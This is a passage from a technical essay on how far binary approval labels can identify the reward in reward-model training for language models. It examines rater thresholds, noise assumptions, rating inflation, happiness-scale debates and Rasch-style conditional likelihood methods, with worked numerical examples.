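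Khan and colleagues prove that this happens in general, and that the jumping contains the missing information. In large samples, weights compatible with all the evidence almost always appear in the estimate, while any others appear at most half the time. Keeping only the weights that would appear in at least, say, three quarters of samples therefore recovers the right set. In the example, this leaves the overlap of the two ranges, 300 to 600 words. When Khan and colleagues applied the method to constituency results from the 2019 British general election, it gave a strictly smaller set of weights than maximum score did.

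### Shape restrictions

Even when the reward is not a weighted sum, labels can identify more than the order of rewards. Matzkin (1992), in *Nonparametric and Distribution-Free Estimation of the Binary Threshold Crossing and The Binary Choice Models*, showed that they can identify both the reward function and the noise distribution without a formula for either, if the reward function has a suitable shape. The paper's shape restrictions include monotonicity, concavity (diminishing returns) and homogeneity of degree one (doubling every feature doubles the reward).

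A restriction on the reward's shape, such as homogeneity, can substitute for knowing the formula of the noise. Suppose the true reward r is homogeneous of degree one. For another candidate g(r) to be so too, g must satisfy g(2r) = 2·g(r), and likewise for every other positive multiple. Among positive rewards, only multiplication by a constant does this, which rules out cubing and every other nonlinear transformation. Concavity alone is a much weaker restriction, because a concave increasing function of a concave reward is still concave.

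Homogeneity is a natural assumption in some economic settings, such as a firm whose output doubles when it doubles all its inputs. It is hard to defend for text. An answer with twice the citations, examples and words isn't obviously twice as good, and since the reward has no natural zero, it isn't clear what "twice as good" would mean.

### Could learned features of text qualify?

In a typical reward model, a neural network turns the prompt and response into several thousand numbers, called the final hidden state, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The reward is therefore linear in these features, but the network usually learns them from the same labels as the weights. If the network is flexible enough, it can produce features whose weighted sum is r, or others whose weighted sum is r cubed, so the linear form doesn't restrict the reward. The results for linear rewards apply only if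 someone fixes the features beforehand, for instance by freezing the network and fitting only the final weights.

Frozen features don't fit the support conditions well either. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) explains that language models normalise the hidden state before the last step, which in the simplest case places it on the surface of a sphere. This means that no feature can take arbitrarily large values. Also, once all the other coordinates of a point on a sphere are known, the last one can take at most two values, so the version of the condition that relies on one freely varying feature fails.

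The version that relies on variation in every direction could still hold on a sphere. One objection is that text is discrete. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) describes the step from prompts to hidden states as a map from a discrete set into a continuous space, and texts of limited length can reach only finitely many points in that space. Labels on such texts can therefore never identify one set of weights exactly. This is probably harmless in itself, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, and the range of weights consistent with the labels could be tiny.

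Coverage is a more serious problem. The analyst needs responses close to the threshold in each of several thousand directions, but real responses are likely to cluster by subject, language and style. Clustering also makes it unlikely that the features have the kind of distribution that makes a wrong logistic link harmless. A version of maximum score that Chen and colleagues designed for neural network software requires the approval probability to have more derivatives than there are features, which is reasonable with five features but very hard to believe with five thousand.

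Kallus accepts that the true reward is generally not identifiable when neural networks are this flexible, and instead studies how well one can learn the policy from paired comparisons. For a flexible reward model trained on approval labels, it is safer to rely on the result that the labels identify only the order of the rewards, and even that result assumes that judgements of every response are equally noisy.

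### Labels without noise

With unrestricted rewards, noiseless labels show only which side of the threshold each response is on. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (Jourdan and Flammarion, 2026) shows how much more these labels can reveal when the whole setup depends on a few parameters, even if the threshold is unknown.

In the paper's main example, an unknown parameter determines the distribution of the samples, and a sample's reward is its log probability density under that distribution. A sample is "good" if its density exceeds a fixed cutoff. For a normal distribution with known spread and unknown mean, the good samples are those within some distance of the mean.

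Suppose the mean is 4 and the good samples are those within 1.5 of it, but the analyst knows neither number. The data contain good samples at 2.6 and 5.4 and bad ones at 2.3 and 5.6. Any good sample must be closer to the mean than any bad one. Since 5.4 is closer than 2.3, the mean is above their midpoint, 3.85. Since 2.6 is closer than 5.6, the mean is below 4.1. The analyst can therefore use these four labels to place the mean between 3.85 and 4.1 without knowing the threshold.

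Pairing every good sample with every bad one in this way makes the error shrink roughly like 1/n, so halving it takes only about twice as many labels. The error of the sample average, which ignores the labels, shrinks like n^(−1/2). The improvement comes from the sharp boundary, because some good and some bad samples fall ever closer to it as n grows. Jourdan and Flammarion prove the result for normal and Laplace distributions, and their experiments with up to 10,000 samples from normal distributions match the predicted rate.

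The method fails for the exponential distribution, whose density always falls as the sample gets larger. A good sample is therefore smaller than a bad one whatever the parameter is, so the pairs carry no information about the parameter. If the threshold is known, the labels do help, because the cutoff between good and bad samples depends on the parameter. The labels typically leave two candidate values, and the right one can be identified from the samples themselves. In general, the method works only if changing the parameter alters the reward in a way that moving the threshold cannot reproduce.

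This result doesn't contradict the order-only proof, because it assumes the reward is known up to a few parameters and a constant. That assumption is doubtful for language models, since people don't approve of responses merely because they are probable. The labels must also be free of error. If a rater mistakenly marked a sample at 4.5 as bad, comparing it with the good sample at 2.6 would put the mean below 3.55. No value would satisfy both that and the lower bound of 3.85. Jourdan and Flammarion leave open how quickly the advantage shrinks as noise increases. They also show that applying the usual logistic loss to noiseless labels can lead to the wrong parameter, however many samples there are.

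The following table sets out what approval labels identify under each combination of assumptions.

| Noise | Reward | What the labels identify |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every response, known link | Unrestricted | Rewards up to a zero point and a unit |
| Same for every response, unknown link | Unrestricted | Order only |
| Same for every response, unknown link, median zero | Unrestricted | Order, and side of the threshold |
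| Varies by response, median zero | Unrestricted | Side of the threshold only |
| Varies by response, mean zero | Unrestricted or linear | Nothing |
| Varies by response, median zero | Linear in fixed features that vary widely enough | Distances from the threshold, up to scale |
| Same for every response, unknown link | Linear in fixed features that vary widely enough | Feature weights up to scale |
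| Same for every response, unknown link | Suitable shape, such as homogeneity, with further conditions | Reward function and noise distribution, after fixing the scale |
| None, unknown threshold | Log density of the normal or Laplace distribution that produced the samples | The distribution's unknown centre |

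## How do raters' thresholds distort the recovered reward?

The results so far assume that all raters share one threshold, but real raters have different ones. *OSReward (2026)*, a test of AI judges that decide whether a computer-using agent has completed its task, found a large cluster of lenient judges that accept almost everything and a smaller cluster of strict ones. Human standards differ too. Many datasets of approval labels don't record who gave which label, so the analyst sees only the share of raters who approved a response. This share is the average of F((r(x,y) − t_j)/s) over the raters j who saw the response, where t_j is rater j's threshold. How badly this averaging distorts the recovered reward depends on what the thresholds vary with.

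### One threshold for everyone

As before, a threshold t that all raters share changes the recovered reward, (r − t)/s, only by moving its zero point. It also affects how many labels the analyst needs. Suppose two responses have rewards 1 unit apart and the link is logistic with s = 1. If the threshold lies midway between them, raters approve the better response 62 percent of the time and the other 38 percent. If the threshold is 4 units lower, the rates are 99 and 97 percent. Both pairs of rates imply a gap of 1, but estimating it equally precisely takes about 15 times as many labels from the lenient raters, because they rarely say "bad".

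### Thresholds that depend on the prompt

Now suppose that raters agree with each other but demand more on some prompts than on others, so that

P(good) = F((r(x,y) − t(x))/s)

Adding any function a(x) of the prompt to both the reward and the threshold leaves every approval probability unchanged, so the reward's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. The labels determine r(x,y) − t(x) in noise units, which is enough to compare two responses to the same prompt but not responses to different prompts.

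For example, suppose a medical answer has a reward of 3 and raters judge it against a threshold of 3, while a limerick has a reward of 2 and a threshold of 0. With a logistic link and s = 1, raters approve the medical answer 50 percent of the time and the limerick 88 percent. An analyst who assumes a common threshold will conclude that the limerick's reward is 2 units higher than the medical answer's, when it is 1 unit lower.

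This mistake adds the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt, so it doesn't change the policy that penalised training produces. It does matter when a developer compares rewards across prompts, for example by keeping the thousand highest-scoring responses in a dataset for further training. That selection may include too many limericks.

Comparisons within a prompt can also go wrong if the analyst fits a simple reward function to all the prompts at once. Suppose every hundred words adds 0.2 to the reward. An easy prompt has a threshold of 0 and answers of 100 and 200 words, and a hard prompt has a threshold of 2 and answers of 500 and 600 words. Reward minus threshold is then 0.2, 0.4, −1.0 and −0.8 for the four answers. A straight line fitted to these values falls by 0.27 per hundred words, so length appears to make answers worse. The slope is negative because the prompt with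 the longer answers also has the higher threshold.

Giving each prompt its own constant would fix this example, but it requires several responses to each prompt, and ordinary thumbs-up data usually have only one. With one response per prompt, separate thresholds could fit every approval rate whatever the rewards were, so the analyst could learn nothing about the reward from the labels. The analyst therefore has to assume something about how thresholds vary, and the most convenient assumption is that they vary at random.

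### Thresholds that vary at random between raters

Let rater j's threshold be t + w·u_j, where t is the average threshold, u_j is a standard normal draw and w is the spread of thresholds. Suppose that u_j has nothing to do with the response the rater sees or with the noise e, which is also normal. The rater approves when

r − t ≥ w·u_j − s·e

The right-hand side is a difference between two independent normal variables, so it is itself normal, with mean zero and variance s² + w². Writing Φ for the cumulative normal curve,

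P(good) = Φ((r − t)/√(s² + w²))

Disagreement about standards is therefore indistinguishable from noise. Inverting the link gives (r − t)/√(s² + w²), so if s = 1, every gap between rewards shrinks to 1/√(1 + w²) of its true size. The table shows the effect on two responses, one at the average threshold and the other 1 unit above it.

| Threshold spread w | Approval of the lower response | Approval of the higher response | Recovered gap |
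|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 76% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0.45 |

Anonymous labels depend on the spread of standards between raters, s, and the wavering within each rater, w, only through the sum s² + w². Raters who share a standard but waver a lot can therefore produce the same labels as perfectly consistent raters with very different standards.

The pooled curve is the right one for predicting what share of users will approve of a response, because it already includes their disagreements. But the shrinkage makes it too flat for predicting how a change in the response affects any one rater's chance of approving it. In the last row of the table, a rater with the average threshold approves the higher response 84 percent of the time, while the pooled approval rate is only 67 percent. *PEBS (2026)*, a method for calibrating reward models to individual raters, addresses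 a similar problem with numerical scores, where a model fitted to pooled scores fits an average rater who may not match any real one.

If thresholds are not normally distributed, the recovered reward differs from the true reward by more than a change of unit. Suppose half the raters have a threshold of 0 and half a threshold of 4, with normal noise and s = 1. Responses with rewards of 1, 3 and 5 get 42, 58 and 92 percent approval. An analyst who inverts the normal link recovers a gap of 0.40 between the first two and 1.21 between the last two, although both true gaps are 2. When a response's reward lies between the two thresholds, improving it changes few labels, because the lenient raters already approve and the strict ones still don't. The recovered order is still correct, because the same mixture of raters judges every response.

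### Comparing topics and groups of users

Random thresholds cause more trouble when their spread differs between topics or groups. Suppose raters share a standard for code but have widely different standards for political answers, with w = 0 for code and w = 2 for politics. A true reward gap of 1 then appears as 1.00 in code and 0.45 in politics. A reward model fitted to both will understate differences between political answers relative to those between coding answers, and a policy trained on it will change less on political prompts than on coding prompts.

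Sociologists know this problem from *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999), which uses the example of promotions to associate professor among 301 male and 177 female biochemists. In separate logistic models, each additional published article raised the odds of promotion by about 8 percent for men and about 4 percent for women, a statistically significant difference. Departments appeared to give men more credit for their work.

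Allison pointed out that the weights in such a model are the true weights divided by the noise scale. If unmeasured influences on promotion varied more among women, all the women's weights would shrink, even if departments valued an article equally for men and women. Consistent with this, every estimated weight was closer to zero for women than for men. When Allison required the true weights to be equal and let only the noise scale differ, the estimated noise scale was 26 percent lower for men than for women. A test did not reject this explanation (p = 0.13). Allison warned against drawing conclusions about actual promotions from these models, which used only a few of the relevant variables.

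If both the true weights and the noise scale can differ between groups, the model is not identified. Allison's remedy is to assume that at least one feature has the same true weight in both groups, and to use that feature to compare their noise scales. Suppose a typo lowers the recovered reward by 0.6 for code and by 0.3 for political answers. If raters mind typos equally in both, the combined noise must be twice as large for politics, and doubling the political rewards makes the two sets comparable. If raters mind typos less in political answers, this correction introduces a new error. A difference in sign can be interpreted without the assumption, because noise can shrink a weight but can't change its sign. If citations raise the reward in one topic and lower it in the other, raters' tastes differ between the topics.

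Choe and colleagues used such a measuring rod in the typing experiment, where economic theory gave expected earnings the same weight for both sexes.

Kuha and Mills argue, against the common view, that differences in noise scale are a problem for such group comparisons only if the researcher is interested in the unobserved variable behind the yes-or-no outcome. This is a good defence of many studies of promotions, which are interested in the promotion itself. It doesn't help someone training a reward model, who uses the labels to estimate the unobserved variable.

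### Thresholds that are related to the response

Random thresholds shrink rewards but keep their order. The order can fail if strict raters tend to see different responses from lenient ones. Let t₁ and t₂ be the average thresholds of the raters who see responses 1 and 2, and suppose thresholds have the same normal spread w in both groups. The recovered gap is

((r₁ − r₂) − (t₁ − t₂))/√(s² + w²)

The sign is wrong whenever the better response's raters are stricter by more than the true gap.

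Suppose a company gives its old model to free users and its new model to paying customers, who expect more. The old model's response has a reward of 0.5, and its raters have a threshold of 0. The new model's response has a reward of 1.5, and its raters have a threshold of 2. With normal noise, s = 1 and no variation in thresholds within either group, approval is 69 percent for the old response and 31 percent for the new one. The analyst concludes that the old response's reward is higher by 1, when it is actually lower by 1. Collecting more labels makes this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

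Assigning responses to raters at random prevents this. If half the raters of each response were free users and half were paying customers, approval would be 38 percent for the old response and 62 percent for the new one. The gap would still be distorted, but the order would be right.

Random assignment can't help if the response changes the rater's threshold. For example, an answer that opens by claiming expertise may lead every rater to judge it more severely. The threshold is then a function t(x,y) of both the prompt and the response, and the labels determine only r(x,y) − t(x,y). Without some restriction on t(x,y), any reward function fits the labels. A developer might reasonably decide to use r − t as the target, since it predicts approval, but it doesn't separate the quality of an answer from the expectations the answer creates.

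### The dispute over happiness scales

Economists have argued over a closely related problem in surveys of happiness. The US General Social Survey asks people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy", and researchers use the answers to compare the average happiness of different groups. In the usual model, each person has a latent level of happiness, and cut-offs on that scale determine the answer. In the approval setting, a group corresponds to a response, differences between its members correspond to noise, and the cut-offs correspond to raters' thresholds.

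Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, showed that answers to happiness surveys rank two groups' averages only under very strong conditions, even if everybody uses the same cut-offs. If the only answers are "happy" and "unhappy", and the analyst assumes nothing about how happiness is distributed, the averages can be ranked only if everyone in one group answers "happy" and everyone in the other answers "unhappy". Suppose 80 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B answer "happy". If everyone who answers "happy" is 1 unit above the cut-off, A's unhappy members are 10 units below it, and B's are 1 unit below it, then A's average is −1.2 and B's is 0.2. The answers don't record how unhappy anybody is, just as approval labels don't record the size of a rater's error.

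With three possible answers, the condition requires that nobody in the happier group choose the lowest answer and nobody in the other group choose the highest. The happier group's share of highest answers must also be at least as large as the other group's share of middle answers. In the paper's empirical appendix, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results (2018)*, Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known findings and found no pair of groups that met the condition.

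Researchers usually get round this by assuming that happiness is normally distributed within each group. Three answers are then enough to estimate each group's mean μ and standard deviation σ, measured against the cut-offs. But the choice of a normal distribution is a choice of scale, and an equally good fit comes from replacing each happiness level h by exp(c·h) for some positive c, which gives a distribution with a long upper tail. The mean becomes exp(cμ + c²σ²/2), which depends on the spread as well as on the original mean. The two groups' means are equal at

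c = 2(μ_A − μ_B)/(σ_B² − σ_A²)

Suppose A has mean 1 and variance 1, and B has mean 0.5 and variance 2. The formula gives c = 1, and any larger c puts B ahead. If the group with the higher mean also has the larger variance, c is negative, and a transformation with a long lower tail reverses the ranking. The ranking survives all these transformations only if the variances are exactly equal, and Bond and Lang rejected equality in every case they considered. Approval labels don't allow that test, because a single approval rate per response can't reveal both a mean and a variance.

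One of the nine findings is that rising national income has not made Americans happier on average. Under the normal assumption, Bond and Lang found that higher income went with lower mean happiness and a smaller spread. A transformation with c = −0.68 brought the relationship between income and mean happiness to about zero. Stronger transformations made it positive, but it became significant at the 5 percent level only when c reached about −2.25.

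All this assumes that raters share the same cut-offs. Bond and Lang note that data with three possible answers can't distinguish between men being happier than women and men having lower standards for calling themselves happy. A fourth answer allows a test. The first two cut-offs set each group's zero point and unit, so if the groups use the scale in the same way, the third cut-off should fall in the same place for both. Bond and Lang rejected the hypothesis that they do in every case where they had the data to test it. Approval labels have only one cut-off, which sets the zero point and leaves none for a test, so separating standards from rewards requires other evidence, such as anchoring vignettes, in which everyone rates the same described cases.

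In *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes*, Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2022) recommend comparing medians instead of means, because medians keep their order under every increasing transformation. Ordinary probit and logit models can estimate the ranking of medians, so many existing results need to be reinterpreted more than recalculated. For approval labels, this means asking whether the median valuation of one response exceeds that of another. But medians ignore how strongly a minority of users dislikes a response, which may matter to a developer, and differences in raters' thresholds can distort a comparison of medians as easily as one of means.

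Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, argue instead that most reversals are implausible. They start with the common practice of scoring the answers 1, 2 and 3, then vary the gaps between the scores. In the American data, the shares of "very happy" and "not too happy" people both fell as income rose. The sign of the income effect flips only if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy", and no choice of steps makes the reversed effect significant. They cite evidence that people use response scales roughly linearly.

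This defence is of little use for approval labels. Two answers have only one step between them, so changing the size of that step changes the unit and can never reverse a result. The remaining dangers are variation within each answer and differences in thresholds. Kaiser and Vendrik regard reversals that rely on variation within answers as highly speculative, and they explicitly set aside differences in how people use the scale.

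The most extensive evidence comes from *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026), which reproduced 73 wellbeing papers with more than 28,000 estimated coefficients. About 25 percent of the results could change sign under a transformation that its experiments on scale use suggested was plausible, and about 60 percent could if any increasing transformation was allowed. Relative magnitudes were much more fragile than signs. For example, the estimated trade-off between income and unemployment varied substantially even under mild departures from linearity. That is discouraging for penalised training, which depends on the relative sizes of reward gaps. More encouragingly, differences in how individuals spaced the points on the scale were mostly unrelated to their observed characteristics. The study did not examine approval thresholds, but if the same held for them, they would behave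 more like random noise than like the paying customers' high standards.

Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, look for the missing information in response times. People tend to decide faster when they are further from the cut-off, so a quick "happy" suggests more happiness than a slow one. In an online survey of about 8,000 people, they asked follow-up questions to distinguish more extreme from less extreme positions among people who had given the same first answer. In all 28 comparisons, the people with more extreme positions had answered the first question faster on average, and 25 of the differences were significant at the 1 percent level.

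This gives a much weaker condition for ranking two groups. Group A is happier if, by every point in time, a larger share of A than of B has answered "happy" and a smaller share has answered "unhappy". The method works best with two possible answers, because a slow middle answer could be close to either cut-off. It ranked the groups in every comparison on attitudes to risk, but often couldn't rank them on patience.

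A company could record how long users take to click thumbs up or thumbs down, but it would have to separate deciding time from reading time, which is longer for long responses. Response times also depend on the distance from the rater's own threshold. A quick "good" could come from an excellent answer or a very lenient rater, so Liu and Netzer still have to assume that everyone shares cut-offs.

### Thresholds that drift

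Thresholds can also change over time. Suppose approval of a model's responses rises from 69 to 84 percent. With normal noise and s = 1, the responses may have improved by half a unit, or the raters' threshold may have fallen by half a unit. The labels from the two periods fit both explanations equally well.

In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online labour market where employers rate the people they hire. The share of contracts with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33 to 85 percent in six years. The researchers needed a second measure of satisfaction to tell whether employers had become more satisfied or less demanding.

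One piece of evidence that employers' standards fell came from private ratings, which the platform collected for ten months without showing them to workers or future employers. The average private rating fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Written reviews also showed a change, as employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early reviews to predict the rating from the text, then applied it to later reviews. They estimated that falling standards caused more than half of the increase in ratings. The true share would be higher if the language of reviews had also become more generous.

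They attribute the inflation to employers' reluctance to give bad ratings. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4 percent gave that worker at least four stars in public. As high ratings become normal, a mediocre one harms the worker more, so employers become even more reluctant to give it. The private ratings began to rise as soon as the platform started publishing their averages, even though it didn't reveal who had given them. This suggests employers were trying to spare the workers, not just avoid retaliation.

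Users who rate a chatbot's answer with a thumb have less reason to be kind, and Filippas and colleagues expect less rating inflation in impersonal settings such as product reviews. Users' standards for a chatbot might well rise instead, as they get used to better answers.

An experiment with human trainers shows how this could happen. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. Participants rated each step from −50 (severe punishment) to +50 (generous reward). In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third round, every dog took the same passable route. Its first step received an average rating of +9.8 from participants who had seen bad behaviour, −18.3 from those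 who had seen passable behaviour and −10.8 from those who had seen good behaviour. On average, participants rewarded or punished the same action depending on how the dog had behaved earlier, although the passable and good groups did not differ significantly from each other.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as the advantage of an action, which is its expected long-run reward minus the average under the learner's current policy. For a single response from a language model, the advantage is r(x,y) minus the average reward of the model's responses to x. That average is the threshold, and it rises as the model improves, so approval could stay near 50 percent throughout training, however good the responses became.

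Pooling labels from different stages of training would then be risky, even if the same people label every stage. Suppose the average reward is 0 in an early round and 2 in a later one. Raters would approve an early response with a reward of 0.5 more than half the time, but a later response with a reward of 1.5 less than half the time. The response with the lower reward would get the higher approval rate, as in the example of free and paying users.

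The dog experiment differs from text labelling. Participants watched one learner over several rounds and knew they were training it, whereas an annotator who sees isolated responses from several models may not know how good each model usually is. Regular users of one chatbot are more like the participants in the dog experiment.

Training can still work when raters' thresholds move, if the algorithm accounts for the movement. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm that treats feedback as dependent on the current policy and uses it to adjust that policy directly, without first estimating a fixed reward. It converges to a local optimum when the feedback equals the advantage. They also describe a robot trained with an earlier method that treated feedback as independent of the current policy. With that method, the robot can unlearn good behaviour if the trainer praises it less as it becomes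 routine.

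## Can repeated labels from the same rater remove the threshold?

Many of the problems with thresholds arise because the analyst doesn't know who gave which label. If a dataset records each rater's identity, and each rater labels several responses, the analyst can compare a rater's labels with one another instead of with other raters' labels. When the noise is logistic, this completely removes differences in strictness without the analyst having to estimate how strict each rater is.

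The standard model for such data comes from educational testing. In 1960 the Danish statistician Georg Rasch proposed that a candidate's chance of passing a test depends on the candidate's ability minus the test's difficulty. In the approval setting, each response is a candidate and each rater is a test, so a strict rater is a hard test. With the noise scale set to 1, the Rasch model is

P(rater j marks y good) = σ(r(x,y) − t_j)

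where σ is the logistic function. The thresholds t_j can take any values, and strict raters may see different responses from lenient ones.

### How the threshold cancels

Suppose a rater with threshold t marks two responses, A and B, and the noise in one label is independent of the noise in the other. The probabilities of approving only one of them are

P(A only) = exp(r_A − t) / D

P(B only) = exp(r_B − t) / D

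where D is (1 + exp(r_A − t))·(1 + exp(r_B − t)) in both cases. Dividing the first probability by the sum of the two gives

P(A good, given exactly one good) = exp(r_A − t) / (exp(r_A − t) + exp(r_B − t)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

D and the factor exp(−t) both cancel, leaving the Bradley-Terry model. A rater who approves A and rejects B therefore provides the same evidence as one who compares the two and prefers A. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) credits this derivation to a 1978 paper by Andrich.

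For example, suppose 1,000 lenient raters each approve A with probability 90 percent and B with probability 75 percent, while 1,000 strict raters each approve A with probability 50 percent and B with probability 25 percent. The expected counts are as follows.

| | A only | B only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient raters | 225 | 75 | 675 | 25 |
| Strict raters | 375 | 125 | 125 | 375 |
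| All raters | 600 | 200 | 800 | 400 |

Among raters who approve exactly one response, three approve A for every one who approves B in every row, so the reward gap is log(3), or about 1.10. The analyst doesn't need to know which raters are strict or how many are. If the labels were anonymous, the analyst would see only the overall approval rates, 70 percent for A and 50 percent for B, and would infer a gap of 0.85, because pooling raters shrinks the gaps.

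A and B can answer different prompts. If a rater applies one threshold to everything, a good mark on a chemistry answer and a bad mark on a limerick amount to a comparison between the two, which raters wouldn't normally be asked to make.

The 1,200 raters who approved both responses or neither contribute nothing to the estimate, because their labels are compatible with any gap. So although the threshold drops out of the estimate, it still affects how much evidence there is. If two responses are 1 unit apart and a rater's threshold lies midway between them, the rater approves exactly one of them 53 percent of the time. If the threshold is 4 units lower, that falls to 4 percent. Knowing an AI judge's identity is therefore of little use if the judge accepts almost everything.

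When raters label more than two responses, the same argument works by conditioning on the number each rater approved. If a rater approved exactly one of three responses, the probability that it was A is exp(r_A) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all three. Conditional likelihood estimation chooses the rewards that make the observed labels most probable, given the number each rater approved.

In *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model*, Yang and Ma (2024) propose a simpler method for large datasets in which each rater marks only a few responses. They randomly divide each rater's responses into pairs, keep the pairs in which the labels differ, and fit a Bradley-Terry model to them. A rater with six labels provides at most three comparisons, although there are 15 possible pairs. Using each label only once keeps the comparisons independent, so the method can produce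 valid confidence intervals. They repeat the random pairing and average the results to recover some of the discarded information. In simulations with 10,000 raters and 50 responses, the method with enough repetitions matched or slightly beat one that used every pair. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) uses the same random pairing with a different ranking algorithm.

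None of these methods can use a rater who gives only one label, and many people click thumbs up or thumbs down once and never again.

### When the cancellation fails

The rater's threshold has to stay the same for both responses. If it rises by half a unit after the rater marks A but before they mark B, the recovered gap is half a unit too large. *Identification in Discrete Choice Models with Fixed Effects* (Johnson, 2004) shows that if each rater's threshold moves at its own constant speed, three labels per rater are too few to correct for the drift, but four can be enough. The analyst compares how often raters approve only the first and fourth responses with how often they approve only the second and third. Since 1 + 4 = 2 + 3, the total drift is the same in both cases and cancels.

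Repeated labels from the same rater cannot remove a change in standards that all raters share. If everyone demands 2 units more of a medical answer than of a limerick, the recovered gap between them is wrong by 2 units, however many labels each rater gives. Knowing which rater gave each label also doesn't help if the response itself changes the threshold.

Differences between raters don't always cancel. For example, strict raters might be only slightly stricter than others about limericks but much stricter about medical answers. The threshold then has a different weight for each kind of response, and Johnson proves that a model with such weights is not identified from a few labels per rater, even with logistic noise.

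Raters must also be equally noisy. If rater j has noise scale s_j, the threshold still cancels, but the probability that A is the one approved becomes σ((r_A − r_B)/s_j). Suppose the true gap is 1. When a careful rater with a noise scale of 0.5 approves only one response, it is the better one 88 percent of the time. For an erratic rater with a scale of 2, the figure is 62 percent. Johnson shows that if every rater has an unknown noise scale, the analyst must use the maximum score principle, which converges slowly. The order of the responses can still be identified, because every rater is more likely to approve the better one.

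The noise in a rater's two labels must also be independent. A good mood that makes a rater more generous to everything in one sitting is harmless, because it acts like a lower threshold. But independence fails if a rater feels obliged to reject something after three approvals in a row, because that label then depends on the earlier ones.

Finally, the raters' labels have to connect the responses. In the earlier two-model example, free users saw only the old model's response and paying customers saw only the new one's, so no rater could approve one and reject the other. If free users and paying customers also labeled a third response, the analyst could estimate the gap between the new response and the third from paying customers, estimate the gap between the third and the old one from free users, and add the two. Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition for finite estimates. However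 one divides the responses into two groups, each group must contain a response that some rater approved while rejecting one in the other group.

### Estimating every threshold

Estimating the thresholds and rewards together, by choosing the values that make the whole dataset most probable, fails when each rater gives few labels, however many raters there are. Errors in the estimated thresholds carry over into the estimated rewards. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described this difficulty in 1948, and it became known as the incidental parameters problem. The thresholds are "incidental" because the analyst has no interest in them.

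With two labels per rater, we can calculate the error exactly. Let g be the gap r_A − r_B. If a rater approved exactly one response, the fitted approval probabilities must add up to one, so the best-fitting threshold lies halfway between the two rewards, g/2 below A's and g/2 above B's. The rater's pair of labels has probability σ(g/2)² if the rater approved A and σ(−g/2)² if the rater approved B. The data are most probable when σ(g/2) equals the share of these raters who approved A.

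In the example, that share is three quarters, so g/2 is log(3) and the estimated gap is 2.20, exactly twice the true one. The fitted model implies that A should beat B by 9 to 1 among raters who approved only one response, but the observed ratio is 3 to 1. Raters who approved both responses or neither don't correct this, because their best-fitting thresholds are infinitely low or infinitely high, which fits their labels perfectly whatever the gap. Recruiting more raters wouldn't help either, because each one adds a new threshold and only two labels to estimate it from.

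If every rater gave two labels, joint estimation would double every reward gap, which would only change the unit. In real data, the number of labels varies by rater, and the error shrinks as raters give more labels. If raters who give many labels mostly ask about code and those who give few mostly ask for poems, joint estimation will exaggerate the reward differences between poems relative to those between pieces of code.

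Another approach assumes a distribution for the thresholds, such as the normal, and averages over it. Conditional likelihood needs no such assumption. Yang and Ma point out that averaging depends on choosing a good distribution. It can also go wrong when strict and lenient raters see different responses, although Chamberlain's *Analysis of Covariance With Qualitative Data* describes a version in which the distribution may depend on the explanatory variables.

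The drawback is that conditional likelihood provides little information about approval rates. Arellano and Hahn (2006), in *Understanding Bias in Nonlinear Panel Models*, note that methods of this kind do not usually extend to average marginal effects. An analyst may learn that a citation adds 0.4 to the reward without learning how many more users would approve, since that depends on how many have thresholds close to the response's reward. Johnson gives an upper limit on the increase in the approval rate of one quarter of the weight, which here is 10 percentage points per citation. The level of the rewards also still has to be set by convention.

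### How much depends on the logistic curve

The cancellation relies on a special property of logistic noise. For any link F, let Q = F/(1 − F) be the odds of approval. Among raters with threshold t who approve exactly one response, the odds in favour of A are

Q(r_A − t) / Q(r_B − t)

The threshold cancels only if this ratio depends on r_A − r_B alone. Among smooth odds functions, only exponentials have that property, and exponential odds give the logistic curve.

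With normal noise and a gap of 1, the odds in favour of A are about 5 to 1 if the threshold lies midway between the responses and 17 to 1 if it lies 2 units below B. An analyst who sees odds of 8 to 1 can't tell whether the gap is large or the raters are lenient.

*Binary Response Models for Panel Data* (Chamberlain, 2010) turned this into a general result for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Each rater gives two labels, the analyst knows the link, and the thresholds can have any distribution, including one that depends on the features of the responses. The model also allows a constant difference between first and second labels. If the features are bounded, identification fails for some range of weights unless the link is logistic. If they are unbounded, the weights are generally identified, but no estimator's error can shrink at the rate n^(−1/2) unless the link is logistic.

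The bounded case is the relevant one for reward models, whose features typically lie on a sphere.

Several later results weaken this conclusion. Zhu (2022), in *New possibilities in identification of binary choice models with fixed effects*, shows that the weights can be identified up to scale without knowledge of the link, even when the features are bounded. It is enough that the data include both pairs in which raters approve the first response more often and pairs in which they approve the second more often, and that the features vary continuously enough. Showing responses in random order makes the first condition easy to meet, unless the order affects raters more than the responses do. The second condition is harder to meet with text, because its features tend to cluster.

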